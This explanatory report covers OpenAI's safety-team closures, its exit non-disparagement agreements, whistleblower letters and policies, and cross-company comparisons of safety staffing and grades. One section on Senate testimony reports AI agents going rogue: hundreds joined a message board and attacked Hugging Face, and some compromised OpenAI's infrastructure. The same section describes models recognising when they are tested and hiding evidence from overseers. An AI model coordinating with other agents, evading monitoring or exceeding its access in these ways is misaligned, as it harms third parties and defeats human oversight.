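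Miles Brundage, the senior adviser who led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, left in October 2024. The team studied how well prepared OpenAI and the rest of the world were for AGI. Brundage wanted more freedom to publish than OpenAI allowed. Fortune (2024) reported that part of the team's work would pass to the company's new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, but that Brundage did not say where the other staff would go. Steven Adler, a safety researcher who had also worked on AGI readiness, left that November. Two months later he wrote that the pace of AI development terrified him.

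Rosie Campbell, another member, testified about the end of the team during the Musk trial in 2026. According to Piedmont Exedra, she said that OpenAI gave the team's members the chance to find other jobs in the company, but that she saw no opening to focus on the work she wanted to do, so she left. She told the court that OpenAI would struggle to fulfil its mission if nobody did such work.

OpenAI disbanded another team, Mission Alignment, in February 2026. Gizmodo treated it as a successor to Superalignment, but the resemblance may be mostly in the name. Altman put Joshua Achiam in charge of mission alignment in 2024 and described a job that spanned the company and included its culture, which is quite different from technical research on controlling superintelligence. Achiam became OpenAI's "chief futurist" after the team was disbanded, and he resigned in July.

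That same month OpenAI moved its safety teams into the research division. Wired broke the story, and Wong relayed it for Bloomberg in *OpenAI safety head Heidecke to leave firm after reshuffle, says Wired*. In a memo seen by Wired, the chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, whose new title was vice president of research and safety. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that Johannes Heidecke, who had run safety systems since 2024, was leaving and that Saachi Jain would temporarily replace him.

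Several outlets reported this, but all relied on Wired, so their agreement adds little evidence. OpenAI's own statements are better confirmation. Chen discussed the change with Wired on the record, and in August, when the company disputed the report about its Preparedness team, it told Constantin that Jain was its head of safety.

Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reported that Sandhini Agarwal, who previously led safety teams, also left in July, and that Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, left after less than a year in the job.

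### Whether fewer teams meant less safety work

Critics tend to read this history as a steady retreat from safety. OpenAI usually answers that the work continues elsewhere in the company. If 25 researchers join other teams and carry on with the same experiments, closing their old team does no harm.

Putting safety researchers with the people who train the model might even help. A separate safety team often gets a model late, when changing it is expensive, while researchers working alongside the trainers can test it earlier and alter the training itself. Holmes raised this possibility in 2024 in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, while granting that critics had good reason to be sceptical. The 2026 move also put an alignment researcher, Glaese, in charge of both sides. Superalignment's own experience suggests that a dedicated team with famous leaders and a public promise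 of computing power can still fail to get it.

But a dedicated safety team also has a manager whose job is to ask for compute and to complain when it is refused. If safety researchers instead report to someone who must also deliver more capable models, that person has to settle the conflict privately, and colleagues may never learn of it. A decline would also be harder to notice than Superalignment's closure was, because almost nobody outside OpenAI would notice if a dozen safety researchers in other teams gradually moved to product work.

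The closure of the AGI Readiness team provides evidence for both sides. Its economic research moved under Chatterji, which is consistent with OpenAI's answer, but Campbell could not find a place to continue her own work. Her testimony is only one person's experience, but it bears directly on whether people whose team closes can continue the same research elsewhere in the company, as OpenAI's answer assumes.

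The two sides are probably counting different things. As OpenAI's models became more dangerous and its customers more numerous, it needed more testing, monitoring and protection against misuse, and its total spending on safety may well have grown. The evidence of decline is strongest for research on controlling systems much smarter than people, which the 2023 pledge was meant to protect and which has no customers waiting for it.

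OpenAI's records could settle most of this. Its supply contracts and chip inventory for 5 July 2023 would show how much compute it had secured, and any document that approved the pledge might show which schedule OpenAI intended. Usage logs would show how many GPU-hours went to alignment research each quarter, and on which generation of chips. Since almost everyone wants more compute, the refused flex requests would be most informative when compared with those of product teams. To test whether the work survived the reorganisations, someone would need to check what the members of each closed team were working on a year later.

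For the promise to be verifiable, OpenAI would have to state which projects count as safety research before anyone added up the computing hours. Otherwise it could reach 20% by widening the category. An outside auditor could read the usage records and announce only the percentage, so OpenAI would not have to publish the records or reveal how many chips it owns.

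## OpenAI's exit agreements and the "Right to Warn" letter, 2024

The people who told Kahn about Superalignment's missing compute stayed anonymous partly because they feared losing their vested equity, the shares they had already earned. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company and warned them that they could lose their equity if they refused.

### How the agreements worked

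At OpenAI this equity took the form of units of a holding company, and most staff assumed that vested units were theirs. But according to Vox, under the holding company's incorporation documents, former employees would lose their vested units if they did not sign a general release within 60 days.

A general release is normally a promise not to sue over anything that happened during the job. Piper (2024), in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*, reported that OpenAI's version also barred former employees from criticising the company for the rest of their lives and from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Someone who signed and later violated either restriction could lose their equity too.

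In return, employees kept the units they had already earned. A contract generally requires each side to give something, so a lawyer could have argued that the promise was void because OpenAI was offering nothing new. But the employee would have had to win that argument in court, risking the equity.

Departing employees also had little time to find a lawyer. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the exit papers expired after seven days. When one person asked for two more weeks, a company representative replied that not signing "could impact your equity" and that OpenAI was "just doing things by the book". Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, called the threat to take back vested equity "egregious and unusual".

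One former employee refused to sign the first set of papers and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then changed its threat, telling him he would be excluded from future tender offers, the occasional events at which staff of a private company can sell their shares. OpenAI could do this and still truthfully say that it had never cancelled anyone's equity.

Suppose an engineer leaves with $200,000 in savings and vested units worth $2 million. If she signs, she keeps all of it but can never publicly criticise the company. If she refuses, she has a week to guess whether OpenAI will carry out its threat. If she puts the chance at one in four, refusing costs her $500,000 on average, and in the worst case she loses about 90% of her wealth. Under the tender-offer version, she would keep the units but might be unable to sell any of them for years. She would bear the whole loss from speaking out, even though most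 of the benefit would go to the public.

OpenAI says it never took away vested equity, "even when people didn't sign the departure documents". If so, the engineer's actual risk may have been close to zero. But she would have struggled to learn this, because the secrecy clause barred former colleagues who had signed from discussing it.

These terms were already in use in November 2023, when the board dismissed Altman and gave the public no examples of his conduct. Former staff who had signed them could not safely support the board's account if that meant criticising OpenAI, though nobody knows whether any would have done so.

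### Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024 and refused to sign the company's exit agreement. He posted that he had lost confidence that OpenAI "would behave responsibly around the time of AGI". He estimated that the equity he was giving up, which was worth roughly $2 million, was at least 85% of his family's net worth.

Because he refused to sign, he could criticise the company and tell people that the exit agreement existed. He was still bound by the confidentiality obligations he had accepted when he joined. He kept his equity in the end, because OpenAI reversed its policy within weeks.

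### What the executives had known

After Piper's article appeared on 17 May 2024, OpenAI told her that it had never cancelled vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Her sources thought this was a change of policy. When she asked whether it was, a spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

Altman apologised the next day. He acknowledged that the exit papers had contained a provision about cancelling equity and wrote that "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that "the team" had caught it about a month earlier.

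Vox then published documents that made these accounts harder to believe. Kwon and Diane Yoon, the head of personnel, had signed a letter telling a departing employee to sign the release within 60 days to keep any vested units. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the non-disparagement agreement. Altman had signed the holding company's incorporation documents on 10 April 2023. Those documents contained the 60-day rule and also let the company cancel the vested equity of anyone it dismissed and choose who could sell in a tender offer. OpenAI did not directly answer when asked how the clauses had got into the documents without Altman's knowledge.

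Altman's signature shows that he could have known about the clauses, but chief executives sign many long documents without reading them closely. Kwon's position is weaker, because the letter he signed stated the condition in one plain sentence. Even if his team did catch the problem a month earlier, OpenAI waited until after the press reports to write to former staff.

Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, said that Altman had "directly lied to employees about the extent of his knowledge and involvement", according to *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit* (Goldman, 2025). He made the accusation in a declaration supporting a brief that twelve former employees asked to file in Musk's lawsuit. He was well placed to know what Altman had told employees, but less so to know what Altman had read. OpenAI did not comment directly on the accusation. Markov had moved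 to Anthropic, a competitor, but a large part of his savings was still in OpenAI equity, and he told Goldman that he would lose a lot of money if Musk won.

### Who was released

On 23 May OpenAI told former employees in a memo that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed the exit agreement. CNBC (2024), which saw the memo, reported that the company also promised not to enforce the non-disparagement terms and to drop them from its standard exit papers. "We're incredibly sorry that we're only changing this language now," a spokesperson said.

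When OpenAI released former employees from their non-disparagement clauses, it excluded mutual agreements, in which the company had also promised not to criticise the employee. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) accordingly described the release as covering "a majority" of past employees. Senior staff who could negotiate their own terms are the most likely to have a mutual agreement, and they may also know the most about the company.

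The company was vaguer about tender offers. It told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work". This would reassure former employees who had joined a competitor, but not those who had refused to sign or had criticised OpenAI.

Outsiders could not easily tell who was still bound by a non-disparagement agreement. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post on an online forum, estimated that more than 500 people might have signed one, and found five who had publicly reported their release. That low number is weak evidence of how many were released, since most people have no reason to announce it. The post also listed former OpenAI staff who had gone on to evaluate AI for governments, including Paul Christiano, then head of safety at the US AI Safety Institute. The list was based on where people had worked and did not establish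 what they had signed. Even so, a government had good reason to ask whether an official testing OpenAI's models had promised never to criticise the company.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that AI companies know far more than outsiders about the dangers of their systems and have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight. They asked the companies to commit to four principles:

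1. A company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and will not punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity or other earned benefits.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation that has the relevant expertise.
3. It will support open criticism and let staff raise concerns about risks with the public as well as those bodies, as long as they protect trade secrets.
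4. It will not retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

Eleven of the thirteen signatories had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind. Seven gave their names, including Kokotajlo and Jacob Hilton, but of these only Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind still worked at either company. The four current OpenAI employees who signed did so anonymously, as did two former ones. Kokotajlo said that the current employees feared retaliation, according to a New York Times report carried by NZ Herald. Their anonymity protected them but kept readers from judging what they were in a position to know. The prominent AI scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

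The signers argued that ordinary whistleblower law would not protect them because it focuses on illegal activity, and "many of the risks we are concerned about are not yet regulated". A month later, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had rushed its safety tests of GPT-4o to meet a launch date it had set itself. Employees told the paper that the company had "squeezed" the process. Testing a model too quickly was not in itself a crime in 2024, so an employee who reported it might have had no legal protection. California has since passed a law that covers some such reports.

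Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticized the signers for calling the company reckless but giving few details. This is a fair criticism of the letter as evidence about OpenAI, since it describes no specific incident that a reader could check. It is less fair to the proposal, because the signers' confidentiality agreements restricted them from disclosing such details.

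Companies have a stronger objection to the third and fourth principles. Developers have legitimate secrets, such as training methods that a competitor could copy or security weaknesses that a hostile state could exploit. An employee who is sincere about a risk may still misjudge what is safe to publish.

The signers partly accepted this. Their third principle excludes trade secrets, and they agreed that staff should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily. They also agreed that once a company had an adequate anonymous process, staff should use it first, but argued that until then staff should remain free to go to the public. However, somebody has to decide whether a process is adequate and whether it has failed. A company making that decision could always say that the process worked, but if each employee decided, the company could not count on keeping any secret that touches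 on risk. The independent organisation in the second principle could have settled such disputes, but the signers did not propose that it should.

### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rules already barred companies from using confidentiality agreements to stop people from reporting possible securities violations to the agency. On 1 July 2024, a letter to the SEC's chair, Gary Gensler, asked the agency to enforce those rules against OpenAI. The letter was sent on behalf of "one or more anonymous and confidential" whistleblowers and referred to a formal complaint they had recently filed, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*.

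Senator Chuck Grassley obtained a copy and wrote to Altman on 1 August. Grassley (2024) asked whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive terms and how many SEC investigations it had faced since 2023. He also asked how many employees had requested permission to disclose information to federal authorities, and whether OpenAI had granted it. Needing the employer's permission would make an employee's right to report to a regulator much less useful.

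No outcome of the complaint has become public. The SEC generally keeps its investigations confidential unless it brings a case, so its silence does not show whether it investigated.

### OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy

OpenAI's October 2024 Raising Concerns Policy prohibited retaliation but treated AI safety mainly as a matter of broken laws or company rules. If an employee objected to a product launch that broke no rule, the policy referred the objection to the team responsible for that subject, which could be the team the employee was worried about.

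In the January 2026 version of its Raising Concerns Policy, OpenAI invites any good-faith concern that a model could harm customers, other people or society, and gives failure to follow the Preparedness Framework as an example. The compliance team reviews the concern with experts and can pass it to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. AIWI had sent OpenAI detailed criticism of the earlier version. Its *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) called the new version the most comprehensive policy among frontier AI companies.

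The company still handles misconduct reports more formally than safety concerns. It aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days and normally gives an update within 30 days, but it sets no such deadlines for safety concerns. It says a safety review is "not considered a formal investigation". The reviewers check whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. This is sensible insofar as compliance staff cannot settle technical disputes about alignment, but it offers little to an employee who believes that the right people have all the information and are still taking an unacceptable risk.

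OpenAI has adopted much of the first two principles in the 2024 letter. It has dropped non-disparagement terms from its standard exit papers, and staff can report anonymously. However, the policy names no independent organisation to receive reports, and those made through the anonymous line reach the board only if the compliance team passes them on.

OpenAI has not accepted the fourth principle. Staff may go to a regulator or to Congress without telling the company, but the policy lists leaks to the media as misconduct. OpenAI (2026) states that its confidentiality agreements still forbid current and former employees to reveal trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures, and cites national security as a reason. Staff in the European Union have somewhat more freedom, close to what the signers wanted everywhere. An appendix explains that EU law may protect them if they go public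 after the company or an authority has failed to act in time, or if they reasonably believe the danger is imminent.

### Anthropic's agreements

Anthropic had also used non-disparagement agreements. In mid-2024 a critic on the forum LessWrong said he was confident, from private information, that the company had asked at least one employee to sign one and keep it secret. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that the company had never tied such agreements to vested equity but had routinely included them in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He wrote that this practice conflicted with Anthropic's mission and that the company had been removing the terms since 1 June.

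McCandlish also said that anyone who had signed was free to say so, and regretted that some agreements had been "unclear" about this. The critic objected that the agreements he knew of had explicitly required secrecy. McCandlish then clarified, in *All of Sam McCandlish's Comments + Replies*, that Anthropic was not claiming it had "never offered a confidential non-disparagement agreement". McCandlish said the company would continue to honour its existing obligations, including those in mutual agreements.

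Severance is normally extra money, so an employee who turned it down would lose less than one who gave up equity they had already earned. Anthropic's practice is therefore milder than OpenAI's, but a secret promise of silence misleads the public in the same way whatever the company pays for it. Outsiders know much less about the exit terms at Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

### What Kokotajlo told the Senate

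Kokotajlo went on to lead the AI Futures Project, a small research nonprofit, and kept criticising OpenAI. In August 2024 he told Fortune that its AGI safety researchers were "individually giving up". On 30 September 2026, he testified at a Senate subcommittee hearing on attacks by AI agents. *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026) adds a second reason for his resignation, his wish to speak more freely.

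Most of his testimony was a forecast. He told the senators that OpenAI and Anthropic were racing to automate AI research, and put the chance of this happening by the end of 2028 at about 50%. People would then oversee AI researchers much as a board oversees a company, and would depend on the AIs to explain what was going on. He also warned that developers were losing the ability to notice misbehaviour, because models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, their written reasoning is becoming a poorer guide to what they are doing, and they are getting good enough at hacking to hide the evidence.

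Very little of this was inside information. Kokotajlo had left OpenAI more than two years earlier, and others at the hearing knew more about that summer's attack on Hugging Face. According to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026), Chris Painter, the president of METR, testified that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents had joined a shared message board and around 700 had taken part in the attack. OpenAI's confidentiality agreements already protected its trade secrets, so it did not need a lifelong ban on criticism for that purpose. The ban would have covered Kokotajlo's opinion of the company and his reasons for leaving.

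He said that several groups of agents had gone rogue, that at least one had seriously compromised OpenAI's infrastructure, and that OpenAI had let METR investigate only one incident, with six days on its premises. The senators could not ask Altman about this. The subcommittee's chairman, Josh Hawley, said Altman had declined an invitation to appear.

Kokotajlo proposed that AI companies be much more transparent about what happens inside them and shift computing power away from automating AI research. He cited estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each spend around half their compute on AI research and development. Cutting this to 10% would free about 40% of their total compute for safety research and serving customers. Senator Joni Ernst objected to slowing down: "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause." Senator Ruben Gallego doubted that China's government, which tightly controls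 the internet, would let AI agents operate unchecked. Their disagreement matters mainly for the compute proposal, since a company can report its incidents without slowing its research much.

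## Safety staffing, spending and reporting channels compared across companies

Kokotajlo's compute proposal would be easier to judge if outsiders knew how much compute safety research gets now. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI do not publish their safety budgets, the size of their safety staff or the share of compute that goes to safety research. Partial figures put xAI far behind the others, and Meta well behind OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The figures are too rough to rank those three by resources or to show whether any of them spends enough on safety.

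### Headcount

The best recent estimate of safety staff comes from a Bloomberg column, Olson's *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026). According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, an unsigned summary of the column, Olson counted about 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. That was about 3.4% of the four companies' more than 11,000 employees. In the summary, OpenAI has about 200 safety staff and xAI has two or three. If these figures all come from the same count, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had about 170 between them. The count leaves out Meta.

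Olson called her estimate rough, and Mentat points out that she did not define a safety role. Her total might include both people who study deception in models and people who remove abusive accounts, or only one of these groups.

Safety's share of a company's employees also depends on who else works there. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, found that sales and related jobs rose from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's open positions in a year, and from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's. One posting may produce ten hires or none, but if hiring follows the postings, safety's share of all employees will fall even if every research team keeps its proportion of safety staff. Safety's share of technical staff would be a better measure, but nobody outside the companies has the figures.

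For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute surveyed companies and asked how many technical staff worked mainly on safety. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named their teams without giving their sizes. Only Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave a number, "10+". xAI had answered earlier surveys but not this one.

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that 604 people work full-time on technical AI safety across companies, universities and nonprofits. Such counts rest partly on guesses from published research and miss people who spend only part of their time on safety. Dividing Olson's 373 by 604 would mean little, because the two counts probably include different jobs.

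### What counts as safety work

Suppose a company has 1,000 technical staff and 100 units of computing a year, divided as in the table. The numbers are invented.

| Work | Staff | Computing | Safety share if this row and those above it count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research and tests for dangerous abilities | 50 | 5 | 5% |
| Product safeguards, such as filters and abuse monitoring | 80 | 8 | 13% |
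| Training on human feedback | 120 | 12 | 25% |
| Everything else | 750 | 75 | |

The company could truthfully report a safety share of 5% or 25%, depending on what it counts as safety work. Most of the gap comes from training on human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the company trains the model to give the kind they prefer. This training teaches the model to refuse to help build a bomb, but it also makes the model more pleasant and useful, so the company would pay for it even if it cared nothing about safety.

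If the company also employs 1,000 people in sales, law and administration, safety staff make up 2.5% of all employees on the narrow count and 12.5% on the broad one. Two honest reports about the same engineers could therefore differ by a factor of ten, depending on which count they use and whether they include those 1,000 people in the total.

In its survey response, Z.ai described its safety team's work as immediate product safety, such as filters and measures to stop users from tricking a model into breaking its rules, so its safety headcount would be zero on the narrow count.

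Computing is just as hard to classify. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it monitors its internal coding agents with one of its strongest reasoning models, set to maximum effort. This monitoring uses more computing as the agents do more work, so an increase could mean closer supervision or just more coding.

### Computing and money

The New Yorker's figure of 1% to 2% covers only Superalignment, an OpenAI team that closed in 2024. There is no comparable figure for Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI, and no current one for OpenAI.

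A fixed amount of computing for safety, like the one OpenAI pledged, would soon become a small share of a company's total. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing quadruples every year, so a safety team there would need its budget to grow as fast to keep its share.

The companies announce donations more readily than internal budgets. In February 2026, OpenAI gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a fund for independent research that the UK's AI Security Institute created. The OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI's nonprofit, has promised $25 billion for health and what it calls AI resilience. It plans to invest at least $1 billion within a year of March 2026. Resilience includes independent testing and safety research, but the foundation has not said how much of the money will go to either, and most of it could go to curing disease.

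Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that backs political candidates who favour AI regulation. Whether this counts as safety spending depends on one's view of the regulation. Gifts like this don't show how much a company spends on making its own models safe.

### Published research

Publications are the only output that anyone can count without the companies' help. The Future of Life Institute counts published work that could plausibly help prevent large-scale harm from misaligned or misused models. It took researcher Zach Stein-Perlman's list, which ran to July 2025, and extended it through May 2026.

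| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 7 | 2 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 | 11 | 12 | 11 | 5 | 0 |
| 2025 | 20 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| January to May 2026 | 8 | 5 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 46 | 28 | 40 | 9 | 0 |

xAI's zero is strong evidence, since a company that trains frontier models and does serious research on controlling them would probably have published something in three years. The gaps between the leading three are harder to interpret. The list leaves out model cards, the documents that accompany a release, although these contain many of the companies' tests for dangerous abilities. It also gives a short paper the same weight as two years' work, and a company may have good reason to keep a result about biological weapons to itself.

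*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026), a blog post, compared the share of publications devoted to safety at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. OpenAI's share was higher than its reputation suggests and was rising, but the error ranges for the leading companies overlapped or nearly did. The comparison used papers from Google DeepMind's index but posts from the OpenAI and Anthropic websites. According to the blog post, OpenAI also seems to require a more substantial result than Anthropic does before it publishes a post.

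A broader definition produces far larger numbers. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) classed 1,178 of 9,439 generative AI papers from January 2020 to March 2025, or about 12%, as safety and reliability research. It compared five companies with six American universities and found that the companies' work increasingly concentrated on the stages before a model's release. If this is right, a company that publishes many safety papers may still know little about how its models fail once they are widely used.

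### Time for testing

A well-staffed safety team can still run out of time before a release, as OpenAI employees said happened with GPT-4o in 2024. The Future of Life Institute asked companies for the longest continuous period that any outside tester had with a model before release. Two companies chose "more than two weeks", and none chose the longer options of more than three or five weeks. These answers cover only the outside tester who had the most time, not the companies' own evaluators.

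How much testers can learn in two weeks depends on what the company lets them do. OpenAI gave some testers a version of GPT-5.5 that it had not trained to refuse harmful requests, and let those who needed it read the model's visible reasoning. Google DeepMind switched off the relevant safety filters for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both companies limited how many queries testers could send, which can matter more than the deadline for testers who want to run thousands of trials.

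Outside testers are also short of staff. More days of early access to GPT-5.5 would not have helped METR much, for example. According to OpenAI, METR had early access but chose not to evaluate the model directly because it had limited capacity and was already working with OpenAI on a longer assessment.

OpenAI told the institute that outside testing finished only after a period of broad use inside the company, so by then staff were already relying on the model and giving it access to internal systems. The attack on Hugging Face later that summer began in one of OpenAI's own test environments, so checking a model just before public release can be too late.

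### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes the broadest comparison of the companies. For the July 2026 edition, its staff gathered public evidence and survey answers on nine companies up to 3 June and sorted this material under 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts then graded the domains they knew about, deciding for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades within each domain, then averaged the domain scores to get an overall score on a scale where an A is 4.0.

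| Domain | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | C+ (2.66) | C (2.28) | C (2.01) | D+ (1.32) | F (0.65) |
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | D- |
| Current harms | B- | C | C | D- | F |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C | C- | D |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- | D+ | F |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- | D+ | D |

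The existential safety grades come closest to measuring whether the companies are ready for much more capable models. In the previous edition, too, every company got a D or an F in this domain. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told Fortune (2025) that the companies had no plan for safely managing the superintelligence many of them were trying to build. The 2026 reviewers gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind some credit for their research and their support for outside researchers, but still found no explicit safety strategy.

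Between the two editions, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. xAI skipped the survey, so part of its fall may reflect limited disclosure. The institute had also added indicators for serious incidents and military use, and reviewers criticised xAI over reports that people had used its chatbot, Grok, to make sexual images of minors.

The index has a large gap on resourcing, because none of its 37 indicators measures a company's safety staff, budget or computing power. The institute also assumes that official reports are truthful and concedes that its method may undervalue safety culture.

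The institute's own politics have a small effect on the scores. One indicator records whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. A company could reject the statement and still run a careful safety programme. But this is only one of ten indicators in its domain, so it cannot explain the gap between Anthropic and xAI.

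### Scores for safety frameworks

Stelling and colleagues' scores for the written frameworks are easier to check. On risk governance, which covers who decides, who can object and who audits, Anthropic scored 49%, OpenAI 35%, xAI 16%, Meta 15% and Google DeepMind 12%. The median across all twelve companies was 20%. Google DeepMind named three internal councils in an earlier version of its framework but later replaced them with the phrase "appropriate governance function".

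Anthropic's framework was unusual in making a specific person responsible for resources. Its Responsible Scaling Officer had to oversee how the company carried out the policy, including "the allocation of sufficient resources". The phrase set no amount, but staff who lacked computing power or colleagues had a named person to complain to.

A company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 54%, compared with Anthropic's overall score of 34%. So at least some of the shortfall is a matter of choice, although a commitment that one company can keep may not suit another.

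One of Stelling and colleagues' criteria, "speak-up culture", measures whether a framework promises staff a safe way to report breaches of it. Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 scored 90%, xAI and Microsoft 75%, and OpenAI 25%. Most of the rest scored 10% or lower. By contrast, the Future of Life Institute rated OpenAI's whistleblowing policy above xAI's, at 5.4 out of 10 against 1.0. The difference is mostly due to where the promises appear. xAI's framework promises to protect whistleblowers, but the company has published little about how. OpenAI puts most of its protections in its separate Raising Concerns Policy, which the "speak-up culture" score does not cover.

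Frameworks also determine how strongly a worrying test result commits a company to act. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported the index reviewers' finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause. Google DeepMind's first framework said the company "would put on hold" development or deployment in some circumstances. The second said its response "may involve" a pause, and the current one makes no such commitment. Meta replaced "Stop", its response to the most dangerous level of capability, with "Develop with Mitigations".

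Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause unilaterally but explained the change at length, which Stelling and colleagues count in its favour. The companies mainly argue that a pause by one developer achieves little if its rivals carry on. Even if they are right, dropping such a commitment leaves evaluators with less power, however many a company hires.

### Whistleblowing policies

Only Anthropic and OpenAI publish a full whistleblowing policy. Google DeepMind relies on Google's public code of conduct and has described its private policy to the Future of Life Institute. Meta publishes a harassment policy and a summary of its whistleblower policy, and is writing a procedure for reports about catastrophic risk. xAI has published no policy, and its score is based on answers it gave for the previous edition.

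The institute scored each policy from 0 to 10 on 29 criteria, drawn largely from international standards. The table shows some of the criteria on which the companies differ.

| Guarantee | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all points | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 1.0 |
| Anonymous contact in both directions with investigators | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
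| Acknowledgement within seven days | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Separate channel for reports about senior executives | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Protection for going public as a last resort | 0 | 5 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Exception to secrecy and non-disparagement terms | 9 | 7 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Protection for reporting breaches of the safety framework | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

An Anthropic employee could report a breach of the safety framework anonymously and still answer investigators' questions, but the policy sets no deadline for responding to the report. An OpenAI employee could expect an acknowledgement within days, at least for a report of misconduct, but would have a less secure way to stay in touch anonymously.

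The institute gave zero whenever it found no information, so a company with a zero may have the protection but not have disclosed it. Anthropic's zero for reports about executives is debatable, because the version of its framework that Stelling and colleagues scored promised a way to take complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer to the board. Google DeepMind's scores may be too high, because many of them depend on its own description of a policy that outsiders cannot read.

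A company's description of its whistleblower protections can be more generous than its policy. The institute asked whether companies protect staff who go to outsiders such as regulators, journalists or civil-society groups when internal channels fail. OpenAI chose the strongest answer, "broadly protected", and added that its policy covers disclosures to government agencies. But outside the European Union, that policy still treats leaks to the media as misconduct. OpenAI also left former employees off its list of people the policy protects from retaliation, although they have made most of the disclosures about the company.

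A company's conduct can undo a good policy. Meta's policy scored nearly as well as OpenAI's, yet Meta has enforced a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook. An emergency arbitration ruling bars her from promoting her memoir, *Careless People*, and she faces a fine of $50,000 for each breach. Although her book is not mainly about AI safety, a Meta researcher considering public criticism of the company would surely notice the case.

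None of the five companies publishes how many reports it receives, how long investigations take or how often people who file reports complain of retaliation. Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens publish annual whistleblowing statistics, so it is hard to argue that secrecy is a practical necessity. A low number of reports could mean that there are few problems or that staff are afraid to report them, but a trend over several years would still be useful.

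### How much would be enough

The best-known standard for safety spending is a third of a company's AI research and development budget. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, called on large technology companies and public funders to devote at least that share to safety and ethical use. A group of Chinese and Western scientists had asked leading developers for the same fraction in October 2023, at a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety.

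The one-third figure is a judgement about priorities, and nobody has derived it from an estimate of what safety requires. Whether a company meets it also depends on who counts as safety staff. If the hypothetical company above measured its research budget by technical headcount, it would need 83 more safety staff to reach a third under the broad definition and 283 more under the narrow one. It could also close much of the gap by relabelling existing jobs as safety work.

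Other standards look at results. The Future of Life Institute suggests that a company should survey its staff anonymously and find that at least 70% agree they can raise safety concerns without fear, and that it should have had no credible case of retaliation in the past two years. The survey would cost little, but a company that ran it itself would have an interest in the result. Homewood and colleagues propose that outside reviewers check whether a company is following its framework, which they distinguish from checking whether the framework is adequate. Anthropic and G42 have promised reviews of whether they are following their frameworks. A company with a tiny safety team could pass such a review if its framework never promised a larger one.

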